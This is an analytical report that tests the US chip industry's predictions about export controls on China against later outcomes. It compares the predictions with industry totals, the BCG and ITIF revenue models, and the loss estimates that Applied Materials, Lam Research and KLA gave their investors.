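# Chip industry warnings about export controls on China, scored against what happened to Nvidia and the toolmakers

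## What the controls restricted and what the industry warned of

US export controls on semiconductors require companies to get a government licence before selling listed chips, or the machines that make them, to listed countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides who gets a licence. It applied them to Huawei, a Chinese chip buyer, in 2019 and to China as a whole in 2022, and has revised them every year since. American chip companies have objected at most steps, predicting that they would lose sales, that Chinese customers would not come back, and that American research would lose the money those customers brought in.

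The rules apply mainly to AI accelerators and chipmaking equipment. AI accelerators are chips that train and run AI models quickly by doing many simple calculations at once, and data centres install them by the thousand. Nvidia, a Californian company, leads this market, and AMD has a smaller share (SiliconANGLE, 2022). Chipmaking equipment deposits thin films of material on silicon wafers, prints circuit patterns on them, etches the patterns in and inspects the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American toolmakers, while ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese, so a rule that binds only American sellers leaves foreign ones free to take the orders.

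China buys both chips and chipmaking tools. Its internet companies run large data centres, its chipmakers need equipment, and its factories use chips of every sort to assemble much of the world's electronics. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's lobby in Washington, called China the world's largest commercial market for commodity semiconductors in its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023). China accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue in 2021, according to PaySpace Magazine's *Nvidia faces ban amidst US-China tech war* (2022). That share included everything Nvidia sold there, including chips for video games, so a rule on accelerators alone put less of its revenue at risk. When the first such restriction arrived, Nvidia's quarterly forecast of $5.9 billion included $400 million in possible Chinese sales, or about 7%,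 SiliconANGLE reported.

### The rules from 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 the bureau began adding Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and its affiliates to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies may supply only under licence. Huawei could still buy chips from factories outside the United States. In May 2020 the bureau restricted part of this supply by claiming US jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chips, and in August it widened the claim, according to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020). In August it also added 38 more Huawei companies to the list and ended a temporary licence that had allowed some trade, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions*.

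Controls on AI chips began on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 accelerators to China or Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) quotes the company's filing about the requirement. General rules followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says they limited China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips, so they affected toolmakers as well as chip designers. The rules left mature chips, which factories make with older processes, largely unrestricted.

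Nvidia then designed two accelerators for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, with performance just below the new limits. The bureau's revised limits of 17 October 2023 covered both chips, and Nvidia brought out a weaker one, the H20. The next package, of 2 December 2024, dealt mostly with manufacturing. It banned the sale of 24 types of equipment and three software tools and added 140 companies to the Entity List, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). It also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* (2024) from the think tank CSIS.

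In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for accelerators. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The government alternately tightened and loosened its controls on China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates of listed companies, and in November it suspended that rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China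 the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government. A rule of 15 January 2026 implemented this by having BIS consider each application individually instead of presuming refusal, according to JD Supra (2026). Conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

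Little came of the reopening. Beijing restricted imports of the H200, and by November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting carried by Financial Express. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October.

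The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect two days later. It requires a licence for accelerators bound for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to an estimate in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Chinese companies already could not freely buy accelerators through subsidiaries abroad, which guidance restated in mid-2026 (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*), but they could rent time on accelerators that others owned. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion,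 and formally repeals the diffusion rule. Congress may go further. On 12 November three House committee chairmen asked for four more measures in the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

### What the industry said

By its own account, the Semiconductor Industry Association represented 95% of the US industry by revenue in 2020 and 99% from 2022, along with nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms. American chip companies sold $193 billion of goods in 2019. The association's members stood to lose their Chinese revenue, and it argued that the United States stood to lose more than that because the revenue pays for research.

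In 2020 the association matched its warnings to the scope of each rule. In an *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* (2020) of 15 May, on the narrower Huawei rule, the association's president, John Neuffer, said the rule appeared "less damaging" than the broad approaches officials had considered earlier. After the wider rule of 17 August, he issued a second *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* (2020), which predicted "significant disruption to the U.S. semiconductor industry" and said that sales of non-sensitive products to China "drive semiconductor research and innovation here in the U.S." The difference counts in the association's favour, because a lobby that objected by reflex would have given the same warning in May.

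SEMI (2020), the trade body for the makers of chip equipment and their suppliers, said that the May rule had already cost $17 million in sales of US-origin goods to firms unrelated to Huawei. It expected the August rule to erode the customer base further.

The October 2022 rules went much further than anything aimed at Huawei, yet they drew the mildest reply. In its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the government to apply them "in a targeted way" and to "mitigate unintended harm to U.S. innovation", which expressed a concern but hardly made a forecast. By July 2023, with more rules under discussion, the association was warning that "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral restrictions" risked diminishing the industry's competitiveness and prompting further Chinese retaliation. When the rules came that October, its second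 *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023) said such restrictions "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere". The diffusion rule drew the gravest wording. In the association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), Neuffer wrote of "unintended and lasting damage" from "ceding strategic markets to our competitors".

Other warnings included figures. The association commissioned a forecast of lost revenue, toolmakers gave investors dollar estimates, and Nvidia's executives made claims about the company's sales and market share.

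### Three claims and how to score them

Nearly all of this comes down to three claims: sales will fall, China will be lost for good, and research will be starved.

The simplest warning is that sales will fall. For the restricted goods this is almost true by definition, since a ban is meant to stop sales. The dispute is over how much sales of those goods will fall, and whether a company's total sales will fall too.

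The prediction that China will be lost for good rests on what the trade calls design-out. A customer who fears that Washington may cut off supply rebuilds its products or production lines around non-American parts, and once it has paid for the change, it has little reason to switch back. SEMI's $17 million, though small, would be an early instance, because no rule stopped those buyers from buying. The Chinese authorities have encouraged such switching. On 3 December 2024, a day after the equipment rules came out, Chinese industry associations began telling their members to look elsewhere for suppliers. The Georgetown research centre CSET, which translated the texts as *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024), reads them as the leadership's view, since the Communist Party controls such bodies. This supports the industry's prediction but also makes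 the effect of the controls harder to isolate, because a government that wants its companies off American chips might have pushed them that way without any controls.

The industry warned that export controls would reduce research. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so lower sales would mean less research, weaker products and, in time, even lower sales. A company could avoid this by replacing the lost sales with sales to other buyers.

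Scoring a prediction requires a measure, a date and a condition. The association's five statements from August 2020 to January 2025 contain no deadline and no figure for the expected damage, so the measures have to be inferred from what the claims mean.

| Claim | Measure | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales will fall | Sales to China; total sales | Sales below what they would have been without the controls | Sales at or above that level |
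| China will be lost for good | Sales and market share in China, above all after a rule eases | Buyers stay away when they are free to return | Buyers come back |
| Research will be starved | Research spending, in dollars and as a share of revenue | Spending below what it would have been | Spending that keeps pace |

This report has to judge warnings that gave no date by the latest figures, from late 2026. That puts the claim that China will be lost for good at a disadvantage, because a single recovery could refute it, but four or five years of data cannot show that a loss is permanent. The reopening of H200 sales might have tested the claim if Beijing had not limited imports. Several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each, and nobody knows how many they would have bought without the limits.

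Conditional warnings are harder to score. "Overly broad" can make a warning impossible to refute, because if sales hold up, the industry may reply that the government kept the rule narrow enough. *Semiconductor lobby warns against 'overly broad' US export controls*, an article in the trade journal WorldECR, treats the October 2023 statement as conditional in this sense. But the association issued the statement in response to the new rules, on the day they came out, so it probably had those rules in mind, even though it said it was still evaluating them. "Unilateral" is easier to check. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, which partly removed the condition for toolmakers, because their customers then had fewer alternative suppliers.

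A prediction is "borne out" if its condition held and the measure moved as predicted, by the date and for the reason given. It is "not borne out" if the condition held but the measure did not move that way. All other predictions "cannot yet be judged", including the January 2025 warning about the diffusion rule, because the government never enforced the rule and sales figures therefore can't show whether the association was right about its effects. The verdicts don't settle whether a warning was reasonable at the time, since most of the statements describe risks, and a real risk may not come true.

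### Gross loss and net outcome

Much of that table depends on how sales would have developed "without the controls." Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so analysts have to estimate it.

An invented company sells $10 billion of chips in a year, including $3 billion in China. The government then bars most of its trade with China, and the next year the company sells $1 billion there and $10 billion elsewhere, or $11 billion in all. Without the rule, we assume it would have sold $4 billion in China and $8 billion elsewhere, or $12 billion. Its gross loss, meaning the sales it would have made to restricted buyers, is $3 billion. Extra sales to other buyers made up $2 billion of that, so the net outcome, meaning the change in total sales, is $1 billion less than without the rule. The company's published accounts still show 10% growth over the previous year. A lobbyist who says the rule cost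 the company $3 billion and a defender of the rule who says sales rose would both be telling the truth.

How much of its lost sales to China a company can make up with other buyers depends mainly on supply. A company that has sold out its production can sell the chips to the next customers in the queue, but one with unsold stock or spare factory capacity loses the sales.

Within days of the November 2026 rule, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might take between $44 billion and $62 billion off Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which relays TechCrunch. Kress told investors that the rule would not affect total revenue, because the backlog of orders for Nvidia's newest chips was so large. Both are forecasts, and Nvidia has reason to reassure investors, just as the association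 hopes to alarm the officials it writes for. If Kress is right, customers in the backlog will buy whatever the rule keeps from data centres that serve Chinese companies, so a gross loss in the tens of billions will not reduce Nvidia's total revenue as long as the backlog lasts.

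## Economic models of lost sales, market share and research

Jefferies and Kress each forecast one company's sales for one year. *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, a March 2020 report, covered the whole American chip industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned it from Varas and Varadarajan, two partners at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. They estimated how much the industry would lose in sales, market share and research because of the conflict with China. They also gave their forecast a rough date, which the association never did in its own statements.

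The client had an interest in an alarming answer. But BCG took sole responsibility for the conclusions and published most of its assumptions, so a reader can follow the calculation and see where it depends on judgement.

### How the 2020 model works

The consultants first estimated demand by dividing the world's 2018 chip sales, about $475 billion, into 32 product lines such as memory, graphics processors and image sensors. They then traced each line to seven kinds of device, from phones to cars, and to the home country of the device maker. By this count, Chinese companies bought $109 billion of chips, or 23% of the world total. American suppliers sold them $49 billion of that, about 45%, which made up 22% of the suppliers' revenue.

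The $109 billion leaves out chips that factories in China put into foreign companies' products, such as Apple's iPhones. Including those gives about $160 billion, the figure people usually quote for the Chinese market. The narrower count suits the question better, since Apple chooses the chips in its phones and has no reason to fear the Entity List. The $109 billion is still an estimate, because no public data show each supplier's sales to Chinese companies by product. The consultants mostly assumed that each supplier had the same share of a product's market in China as it had worldwide.

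Next they estimated how far Chinese buyers would replace American suppliers. For companies on the Entity List they assumed that all purchases from American firms would stop. Other Chinese companies could go on buying, but Varas and Varadarajan expected design-out among them too, to an extent that depended on what else was for sale:

| Suppliers outside the United States | American supplies that unlisted buyers replace |
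|---|---|
| At least one with 10% or more of the world market | 50–100% |
| Only small ones, which together hold 10% or more | 30–40% |
| Almost none, because US companies hold over 90% | None |

Established alternatives existed for about 73% of Chinese demand.

In the last step of the model, lost sales weaken American companies' research, and weaker research then loses them more sales, including to customers outside China. The consultants made this effect stronger for product lines that need a lot of research. The effect added losses equal to 30% to 40% of the revenue that American companies would lose in China.

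The model covers two scenarios. In the status quo scenario, the restrictions of early 2020 stay in force. US chip companies' revenue falls by 16%, or $36 billion at 2018 levels, and their share of world sales falls from 48% to 40%, mostly within two to three years. Chinese suppliers pick up about half of the lost revenue, which raises their world share from 3% to about 7%.

Only $8 billion of the $36 billion comes from the ban on supplying listed companies. Another $19 billion comes from Chinese companies that remain free to buy the chips but design them out of their products, and $8 billion comes from the cuts in research. A small shift in sales between Chinese and foreign device makers accounts for the rest. The forecast therefore depends mainly on how nervous Chinese buyers would become, which is much harder to estimate than which sales a rule would block.

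In the decoupling scenario, the US government bans all chip sales to Chinese customers. American chip companies' revenue falls by 37%, or $83 billion, and their share of the world market drops to 30%. South Korea soon takes the lead, but China eventually overtakes it, with more than 30% of the market.

Research falls by 13% to 25% in the status quo scenario and by 30% to 60% under decoupling. At the low end, companies keep research at the same share of revenue. At the high end, they cut deeper to raise their profit margins, because investors who can no longer expect growth will want something in its place. (A constant share ought to turn a 16% fall in revenue into a 16% fall in research. The consultants' 13% is close to the revenue loss before the research effect adds to it, about 12%, so they probably calculated it from that.)

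The consultants also expected Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for self-sufficiency in advanced industries, to lower the US share to between 43% and 46% on its own. Under the plan, Chinese buyers would have replaced some foreign chips whatever Washington did.

### The forecasts against industry totals

The 2024 figures below come from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025). The 2025 figures come from *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* by LaRocca (2026), the association's director of market research.

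| | 2018 | Forecast: no US restrictions | Forecast: status quo | Forecast: decoupling | Actual 2024 | Actual 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of world sales | 48% | 43–46% | 40% | 30% | 50.4% | 53.4% |
| US sales ($bn) | 226 | 205–220 | 190 | 143 | 318 | 425 |
| US research ($bn) | 40 | 36–39 | 30–35 | 16–28 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Chinese share of world sales | 3% | 7–10% | about 7% | 10%, later over 30% | 4.5% | – |

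The status quo forecast was conditional on the 2020 restrictions staying in place, and the government kept them and added more. Under that forecast the US share should have fallen, but it rose. In 2025 it was the highest since 1984, LaRocca noted. The association has since used the figure in its lobbying, telling the US Trade Representative that any intervention should maintain and strengthen this position, according to Opportimes' *Top 5 Facts About the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2026).

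The forecast was also wrong about timing. Most of the damage should have arrived by 2022 or 2023, but the growth rates in the 2025 factbook imply that American companies had sales of about $265 billion in 2023, or 50% of a world market of about $527 billion. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2024 Factbook* (2024) also put their share at nearly half.

Dollar sales in 2026 are likely to move further from the forecast, whatever happens to market shares. In February the association expected world sales of roughly $1 trillion this year, according to Electronics360's *SIA* (2026). LaRocca reported that by August the industry's statistical body, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), was projecting $1.5 trillion.

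The sources define research spending differently. BCG counted only the 20 largest American companies, which make over 90% of the industry's sales, while the association's totals cover the whole industry. Raising BCG's $40 billion by roughly a tenth gives about $44 billion for 2018. I-Connect007's *New Report Highlights Strength of U.S. Semiconductor Industry and Continued Challenges* gives the association's total for 2020 as $44 billion too, so research spending seems to have stayed flat from 2018 to 2020 and then grown quickly.

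There are also two totals for American chip companies' research spending in 2024. The association's factbook gives $70.0 billion, based on company filings. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, gives $56.2 billion. That is 17.7% of the companies' sales, a ratio taken from a different page of the same factbook, which cites a European survey of company research budgets. The association attributes the gap between such ratios to differences in method and source and calls it slight, but here it amounts to $14 billion. Even the lower total is 40% above BCG's figure for 2018 and about double the $30 billion or less that BCG expected in the worse version of its status quo scenario.

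China's share of world sales rose to only 4.5% in 2024, below the consultants' forecast for the status quo scenario and even below their forecast for no American restrictions. The official count may be somewhat low because it can miss chips that a company makes for itself, and Huawei designs most of the chips in its own phones. For the true share to be 7%, the count would have to miss about $16 billion of chips a year.

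The consultants may have meant only that the US share would be 8 points lower than otherwise, not to predict totals, since they applied their percentages to a fixed picture of 2018 and the market would have grown in any case. On that reading, American companies would have held about 58% of the world market in 2024 and 61% in 2025 without the restrictions. The consultants' own figure without restrictions was 46% at best, so something they did not foresee would have had to raise the American share by at least 12 points. The obvious candidate is the boom in AI chips.

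### Policy, the AI boom and the share without Nvidia

The industry can defend the forecast by pointing out that the government followed neither scenario and by arguing that AI sales hid the damage.

Washington followed neither scenario. From October 2022 the controls went well beyond the Entity List, but Chinese companies could still buy most kinds of chip. The decoupling forecast cannot yet be judged, because the ban it assumed never came. The status quo forecast is harder to defend. Stricter rules than the consultants assumed should have produced larger losses than they predicted, but actual losses did not reach even the predicted size.

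American companies held over 90% of the market for graphics processors, the product line that Nvidia's accelerators grew out of. Under the substitution rules, Chinese companies that could still buy such chips would have replaced none of them. The 2022 controls hit hardest where Varas and Varadarajan had expected the least voluntary switching, so Nvidia's Chinese sales are a poor test of the $19 billion of design-out they predicted in phones, computers and consumer electronics.

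The argument about AI is more serious, and the simplest way to test it is to take Nvidia out of the totals. Nvidia's revenue was about $12 billion in the fiscal year closest to 2018, $61 billion in the one closest to 2023, $130 billion for 2024 and $216 billion for 2025. Treating all of this as chip sales overstates Nvidia's contribution to the association's totals, because the company also sells networking equipment, complete systems and software, and its accelerators contain memory that it buys from other chipmakers. The last column below therefore counts only 60% of its revenue, a guess meant to show how much the result depends on this assumption. Both columns subtract Nvidia from American sales and from world sales.

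| Year | US share | Without Nvidia, all its revenue counted | Without Nvidia, 60% counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48% | 46% | 47% |
| 2023 | 50% | 44% | 47% |
| 2024 | 50% | 38% | 43% |
| 2025 | 53% | 36% | 44% |

So the industry has a point, because the American share without Nvidia has fallen since 2018. If all of Nvidia's revenue counts, that share fell by 8 or 9 points by 2024, almost exactly what the consultants forecast. If 60% counts, it fell by about 3 points, which is within the 2 to 5 points they expected from Chinese industrial policy alone. The calculation still includes AI chips sold by other American companies, which raises their share.

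The timing fits less well. By 2023, when most of the damage should have been done, the rest of the industry had lost about 2 points at most. The larger drop came in 2024, and the association's figures suggest that it had little to do with China. World sales of memory chips rose by 79% that year, and the two leading makers are South Korean. South Korea's share of the market without Nvidia was between 24% and 27% in 2024, compared with 24% of the whole market in 2018. That is close to the 26% the consultants forecast, but the jump in memory sales would have produced it even without export controls.

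Chinese suppliers gained less than the consultants predicted, though they should have gained the most. Excluding Nvidia raises their 2024 share only to between 5% and 6%. This is the best evidence against the forecast because it bears on both the size of the predicted loss and how it was supposed to happen. If nervous Chinese buyers had dropped American chips on the expected scale, Chinese companies would have sold many more of their own.

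Varas and Varadarajan expected American companies to lose more than half of their business in China. The Semiconductor Industry Association's figure for 2024, 50.7% of the Chinese market, seems to contradict that forecast but may not reflect actual sales in China. The association gives American companies nearly the same share, between 50.9% and 51.1%, in the Americas, in Europe and in Asia outside China and Japan, and real markets are seldom so alike. It may have applied worldwide shares to each region, as the consultants did, in which case the 50.7% cannot show whether Chinese buyers switched suppliers.

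The factbook confirms a gross loss of sales. It attributes the decline in chip shipments to China since 2022 partly to export controls on high-value chips and partly to faster growth elsewhere. In 2024, sales in China fell by 1% while sales in the Americas rose by 45%.

Removing Nvidia is a harsh test, because any industry looks worse without its most successful company, and Nvidia was the main target of the controls on AI chips. The prediction was about the American industry as a whole, and it did not come true. Export controls may still have hurt some American chip companies, with Nvidia's growth hiding the damage in the totals. The company accounts are a better place to look for that.

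### Do sales pay for research?

The prediction about research rests on an argument about scale, which Varas and Varadarajan describe as a virtuous circle. American companies spent about 17% of revenue on research in 2018. This gave them better products, which brought them more customers and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips) of 62%, 11 points above foreign rivals. The extra profit paid for the next round of research. The United States accounts for less than a quarter of world demand, so the circle depends on foreign customers.

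Losing $36 billion of sales at a 62% gross margin means losing about $22 billion of gross profit, more than half of what the 20 largest companies spent on research in 2018. No industry could absorb that without cutting something. But the consultants assumed that the cuts would fall on research and investment in every case. Companies protect their profit margins at the low end of the consultants' range and raise them at the high end. The consultants did not model a case in which shareholders accept lower profits for a while so that research can continue.

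American chip companies have made that choice before. When sales collapsed in 2001 and 2002, research spending rose as a share of revenue, which the Semiconductor Industry Association attributes to the industry's "commitment to the future of technology despite an economic downturn". The association also describes research spending as consistently high regardless of sales. Both statements are in tension with its argument that export controls would reduce research by reducing sales. It could fairly reply that companies keep funding research through a slump because they expect customers to return, and that they would have no reason to do so if they lost their Chinese customers permanently.

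Research spending does not follow sales closely when sales rise, either. Between 2024 and 2025 American chip sales rose by $107 billion and research spending by $6.8 billion, or about 6 cents for each extra dollar of sales. Research fell from 22% of sales to 18%. One year is weak evidence, since companies need time to hire engineers and start projects, but it shows that the average ratio of research to sales is a poor guide to how research changes when sales do. The fall in the ratio is not evidence that export controls deprived research of money, because controls can only reduce revenue, and the ratio fell because research grew more slowly than record revenue.

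The consultants used telecoms equipment makers as their evidence for the downward spiral. Lucent, Nortel and Motorola had combined revenue of about $100 billion in 2000 and lost 45% of it in five years. They kept spending 12% of revenue on research, so their research spending also fell by 45%, to $6.7 billion, just as networks were moving to new wireless standards. European rivals eventually bought all three, and Chinese companies now hold 38% of the market. The example shows that the spiral can happen, but it began with a worldwide collapse in demand after the dot-com bubble, when no other customers could make up for the lost sales. Since 2022, chip companies have mostly had more demand than they could meet.

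Varas and Varadarajan also wrote that an American industry that lost its lead would be extremely unlikely to regain it. American chipmakers have done so once before. They lost 19 percentage points of world market share and first place to Japan in the 1980s, but were back at 50% by 1997, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. China is a larger rival than Japan was and spends more public money on chips, so American firms might not recover a second time. Still, the chip industry's own history deserves at least as much weight as that of telecoms equipment.

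Judged by industry totals, the prediction that export controls would leave too little money for research did not come true. American companies might have spent even more on research without the controls, but showing that would require a comparison between companies.

### ITIF's model of a full decoupling

Five years after the BCG study, Long modelled for ITIF what would happen if American companies lost the Chinese market altogether, a scenario she called hypothetical. No such break has occurred, so her forecast cannot yet be judged, but its assumptions can be. They matter because she concludes from the model that policymakers should keep export controls on chips to a minimum.

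The central calculation starts with world chip sales of $630.5 billion in 2024, of which China bought 24%, or $151.3 billion. American companies supplied 50.7% of China's purchases, or $76.7 billion, and would lose all of it under full decoupling. They spend 17.7% of revenue on research, so their research spending would fall by about $13.6 billion, or 24%, from $56.2 billion to about $43 billion.

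All the inputs come from the association's factbook, which is not consistent with itself. On one page China is 24% of the world market. On another it is a market of $185.1 billion, or 29%. The 50.7% belongs with the larger figure, because the American shares of the five regional markets on that page add up to the correct total of $318 billion. Research intensity is 17.7% by the European survey and 22% by company filings. The loss of research then depends on which pages one uses:

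| American sales in China | Research at 17.7% of sales | Research at 22% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | $16.9 billion |
| $93.8 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Long chose the lowest of these, so that choice does not inflate her result. The result may still be too high because the association counts chips by where they are delivered, so its Chinese market includes those that go into iPhones and other foreign products. If Apple had to leave China, it would assemble phones elsewhere with much the same chips. In 2018, Chinese device makers accounted for about two-thirds of the larger count of the Chinese market. If that still holds, the $76.7 billion of sales falls to about $52 billion, and the loss of research to about $9 billion.

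The model's most important assumption is that American companies find no other buyers. Foreign suppliers take over the whole $76.7 billion, and nothing else changes: South Korean companies gain $20.6 billion, European ones $15.3 billion, Taiwanese ones $14.1 billion, and so on down to $9.1 billion for mainland China. But a South Korean memory maker whose factories are full cannot sell more to China without selling less to someone else, and that customer then needs a new supplier, who may well be American. Much of the trade would shift between suppliers rather than disappear. If foreign suppliers had idle factories, they could serve China and keep their other customers, and the American loss would be real. The model leaves out factory capacity, so it makes no distinction between a year of shortage and a year of glut.

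A fuller formula is lost research = lost sales × share not replaced × research cut per dollar of net loss. Long sets the share not replaced at 100% and the cut at 17.7 cents. If other buyers made up half of the lost sales, lost research would be $6.8 billion. If companies also cut research by only 6 cents per dollar, the rate at which they raised it in 2025, it would be a little over $2 billion. Neither figure is a forecast, and a permanent loss of China might well lead to deeper cuts, but Long's $13.6 billion assumes that nothing offsets the lost sales.

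She calls the constant 17.7% conservative, arguing that companies usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls. In 2001 and 2002, however, they spent a larger share.

Her long-run forecasts contain no downward spiral, although she warns of one in the text of the report. Under full decoupling, the US share of world sales is 38% after five years and 40% after ten. It recovers because she assumes that the world market will grow faster than US sales to China would have. BCG, which assumed that lower research spending would reduce later sales, expected 30%. Long cites the BCG study in support of her own forecast, but the two are less alike than that suggests.

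American companies sold $425 billion of chips in 2025, already more than the $396 billion the model projects for 2029 without decoupling. The increase over 2024 alone was larger than the total loss of Chinese sales in the model. That loss would still matter, since with access to China the companies could have had both the growth and the Chinese sales. But even under a complete ban, with no other buyers replacing Chinese orders, the industry's sales in 2025 would have been higher than in 2024.

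Long also ran milder scenarios. In one, which resembles BCG's status quo scenario, the government bars sales only to companies on the Entity List. She assumed that this would cost American companies 10% of their revenue from China, or $7.7 billion, and about $1.4 billion of research spending. BCG had expected them to lose 55% of their Chinese revenue and $5 billion to $10 billion of research spending. Most of the difference comes from design-out, which Long's model leaves out and which accounts for more than half of the damage in BCG's estimate.

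## What toolmakers said they would lose and what they reported

Toolmakers could estimate their losses from their own order books, while BCG and ITIF had to assume how Chinese customers would react to export controls. In October and November 2022, within six weeks of the new rules, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA each told investors how much revenue the rules would cost them over the following year. These are the easiest of the industry's predictions to test, because each includes an amount, a period and a cause. The companies also had less reason than a lobby to exaggerate, because investors can sue over misleading forecasts. They still had some reason to overstate their losses, since low expectations are easier to beat.

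Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials* lists the chips that brought a Chinese factory under the rules: processors and similar chips with three-dimensional transistors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, flash memory (which stores data in phones and drives) with 128 or more layers, and DRAM (a computer's working memory) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. An American toolmaker needed a licence to supply such a factory, and officials were to refuse applications by default.

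The losses began at once because spare parts and service needed licences too. Jia (2022), in *China Chip Gear Ban May Whack $2.5 Billion Off Lam’s Revenue*, reported that American companies began pulling their employees out of Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese maker of flash memory, and the contract chipmaker SMIC in mid-October. Yangtze Memory, whose 128-layer chips fell within the ban, was an important customer of Lam's.

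### How the companies built their estimates

| Company | Period | Expected loss of revenue | Share of yearly revenue | Sales to other buyers instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Fiscal 2023, to October 2023 | Up to $2.5bn, or $1.5–2bn after licences and customers' changes of plan | 6–10% | Not counted |
| Lam Research | Calendar 2023 | $2–2.5bn | 10–12% | Assumed unlikely in 2023 |
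| KLA | Calendar 2023 | $600–900m | 6–8% | Not counted, but expected |

(The shares for Lam and KLA compare the loss with four times their revenue in the quarter to September 2022.)

Applied Materials called the $2.5 billion "unmitigated". In its *Q4 Fiscal 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, and its finance chief, Brice Hill, said that they hoped to reduce this by $500 million to $1 billion. Tom's Hardware quotes Hill describing two ways to do so. Some customers could show that their technology was within the limits, and Applied could then get a licence or other approval to supply them. Others might change their plans to stay below the limits. Tom's Hardware speculated that SMIC might develop a 17-nanometre process for this purpose, but doubted that this would help soon, because SMIC's customers would have to redesign their chips.

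Hill called the remaining $1.5 to $2 billion a "net impact", but it is still a gross loss because both ways of reducing it involve the restricted customers.

KLA, which makes inspection equipment, described its estimate of $600 million to $900 million more exactly, as a "gross direct impact" (*Letter to Shareholders*, 2022). The company added up the orders it already held from affected customers and those its sales staff expected, with service making up 10% to 15% of the total. It had not yet subtracted anything for tools it could redirect to other customers, though it expected to redirect some during 2023 because those customers faced long waits for some of its products.

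Lam's estimate comes closest to a forecast of net harm. It covered tools, spare parts and service, and it assumed that sales to the restricted customers would otherwise have grown in 2023, so some of the $2 to $2.5 billion was business Lam did not yet have. When an analyst asked whether other chipmakers might buy the equipment that Chinese companies no longer could, Lam's managers thought this probably wouldn't happen in 2023, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. Lam was then earning about $1.5 billion a quarter in China, so the expected loss was equal to between a third and two-fifths of its annual business there.

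Press coverage left out most of these qualifications. Jia's headline gave the top of Lam's range. Tom's Hardware wrote that the sanctions "would cost" Applied $2.5 billion, although the article also quoted Hill's lower figure. A reader of the headlines would have expected revenue to fall by those amounts, but only Lam had come close to saying that.

### The first affected quarters

The controls arrived three weeks before the end of Applied Materials' fiscal year. On 12 October the company forecast that they would reduce revenue for the quarter by about $400 million, give or take $150 million (Applied Materials, 2022). It cut its forecast of total revenue by only $250 million, from $6.65 billion to $6.4 billion, because parts were becoming easier to get.

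In November Applied reported that the rules had cost it about $280 million, near the bottom of its forecast range of $250 million to $550 million. Total revenue was a record of nearly $6.75 billion, which exceeded both the top of the October forecast and the midpoint of the forecast Applied had made before the rules existed. Applied had expected the rules to reduce its revenue by about $400 million, but its revenue still grew.

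The $280 million is Applied's own estimate, and outsiders cannot check it, or any other gross loss that the toolmakers reported, against the accounts.

Applied raised its estimate of the loss from about $400 million to $490 million for the next quarter, the first of the forecast year. Four quarters at that rate would total just under $2 billion, so the $2.5 billion forecast allowed for losses to grow during the year.

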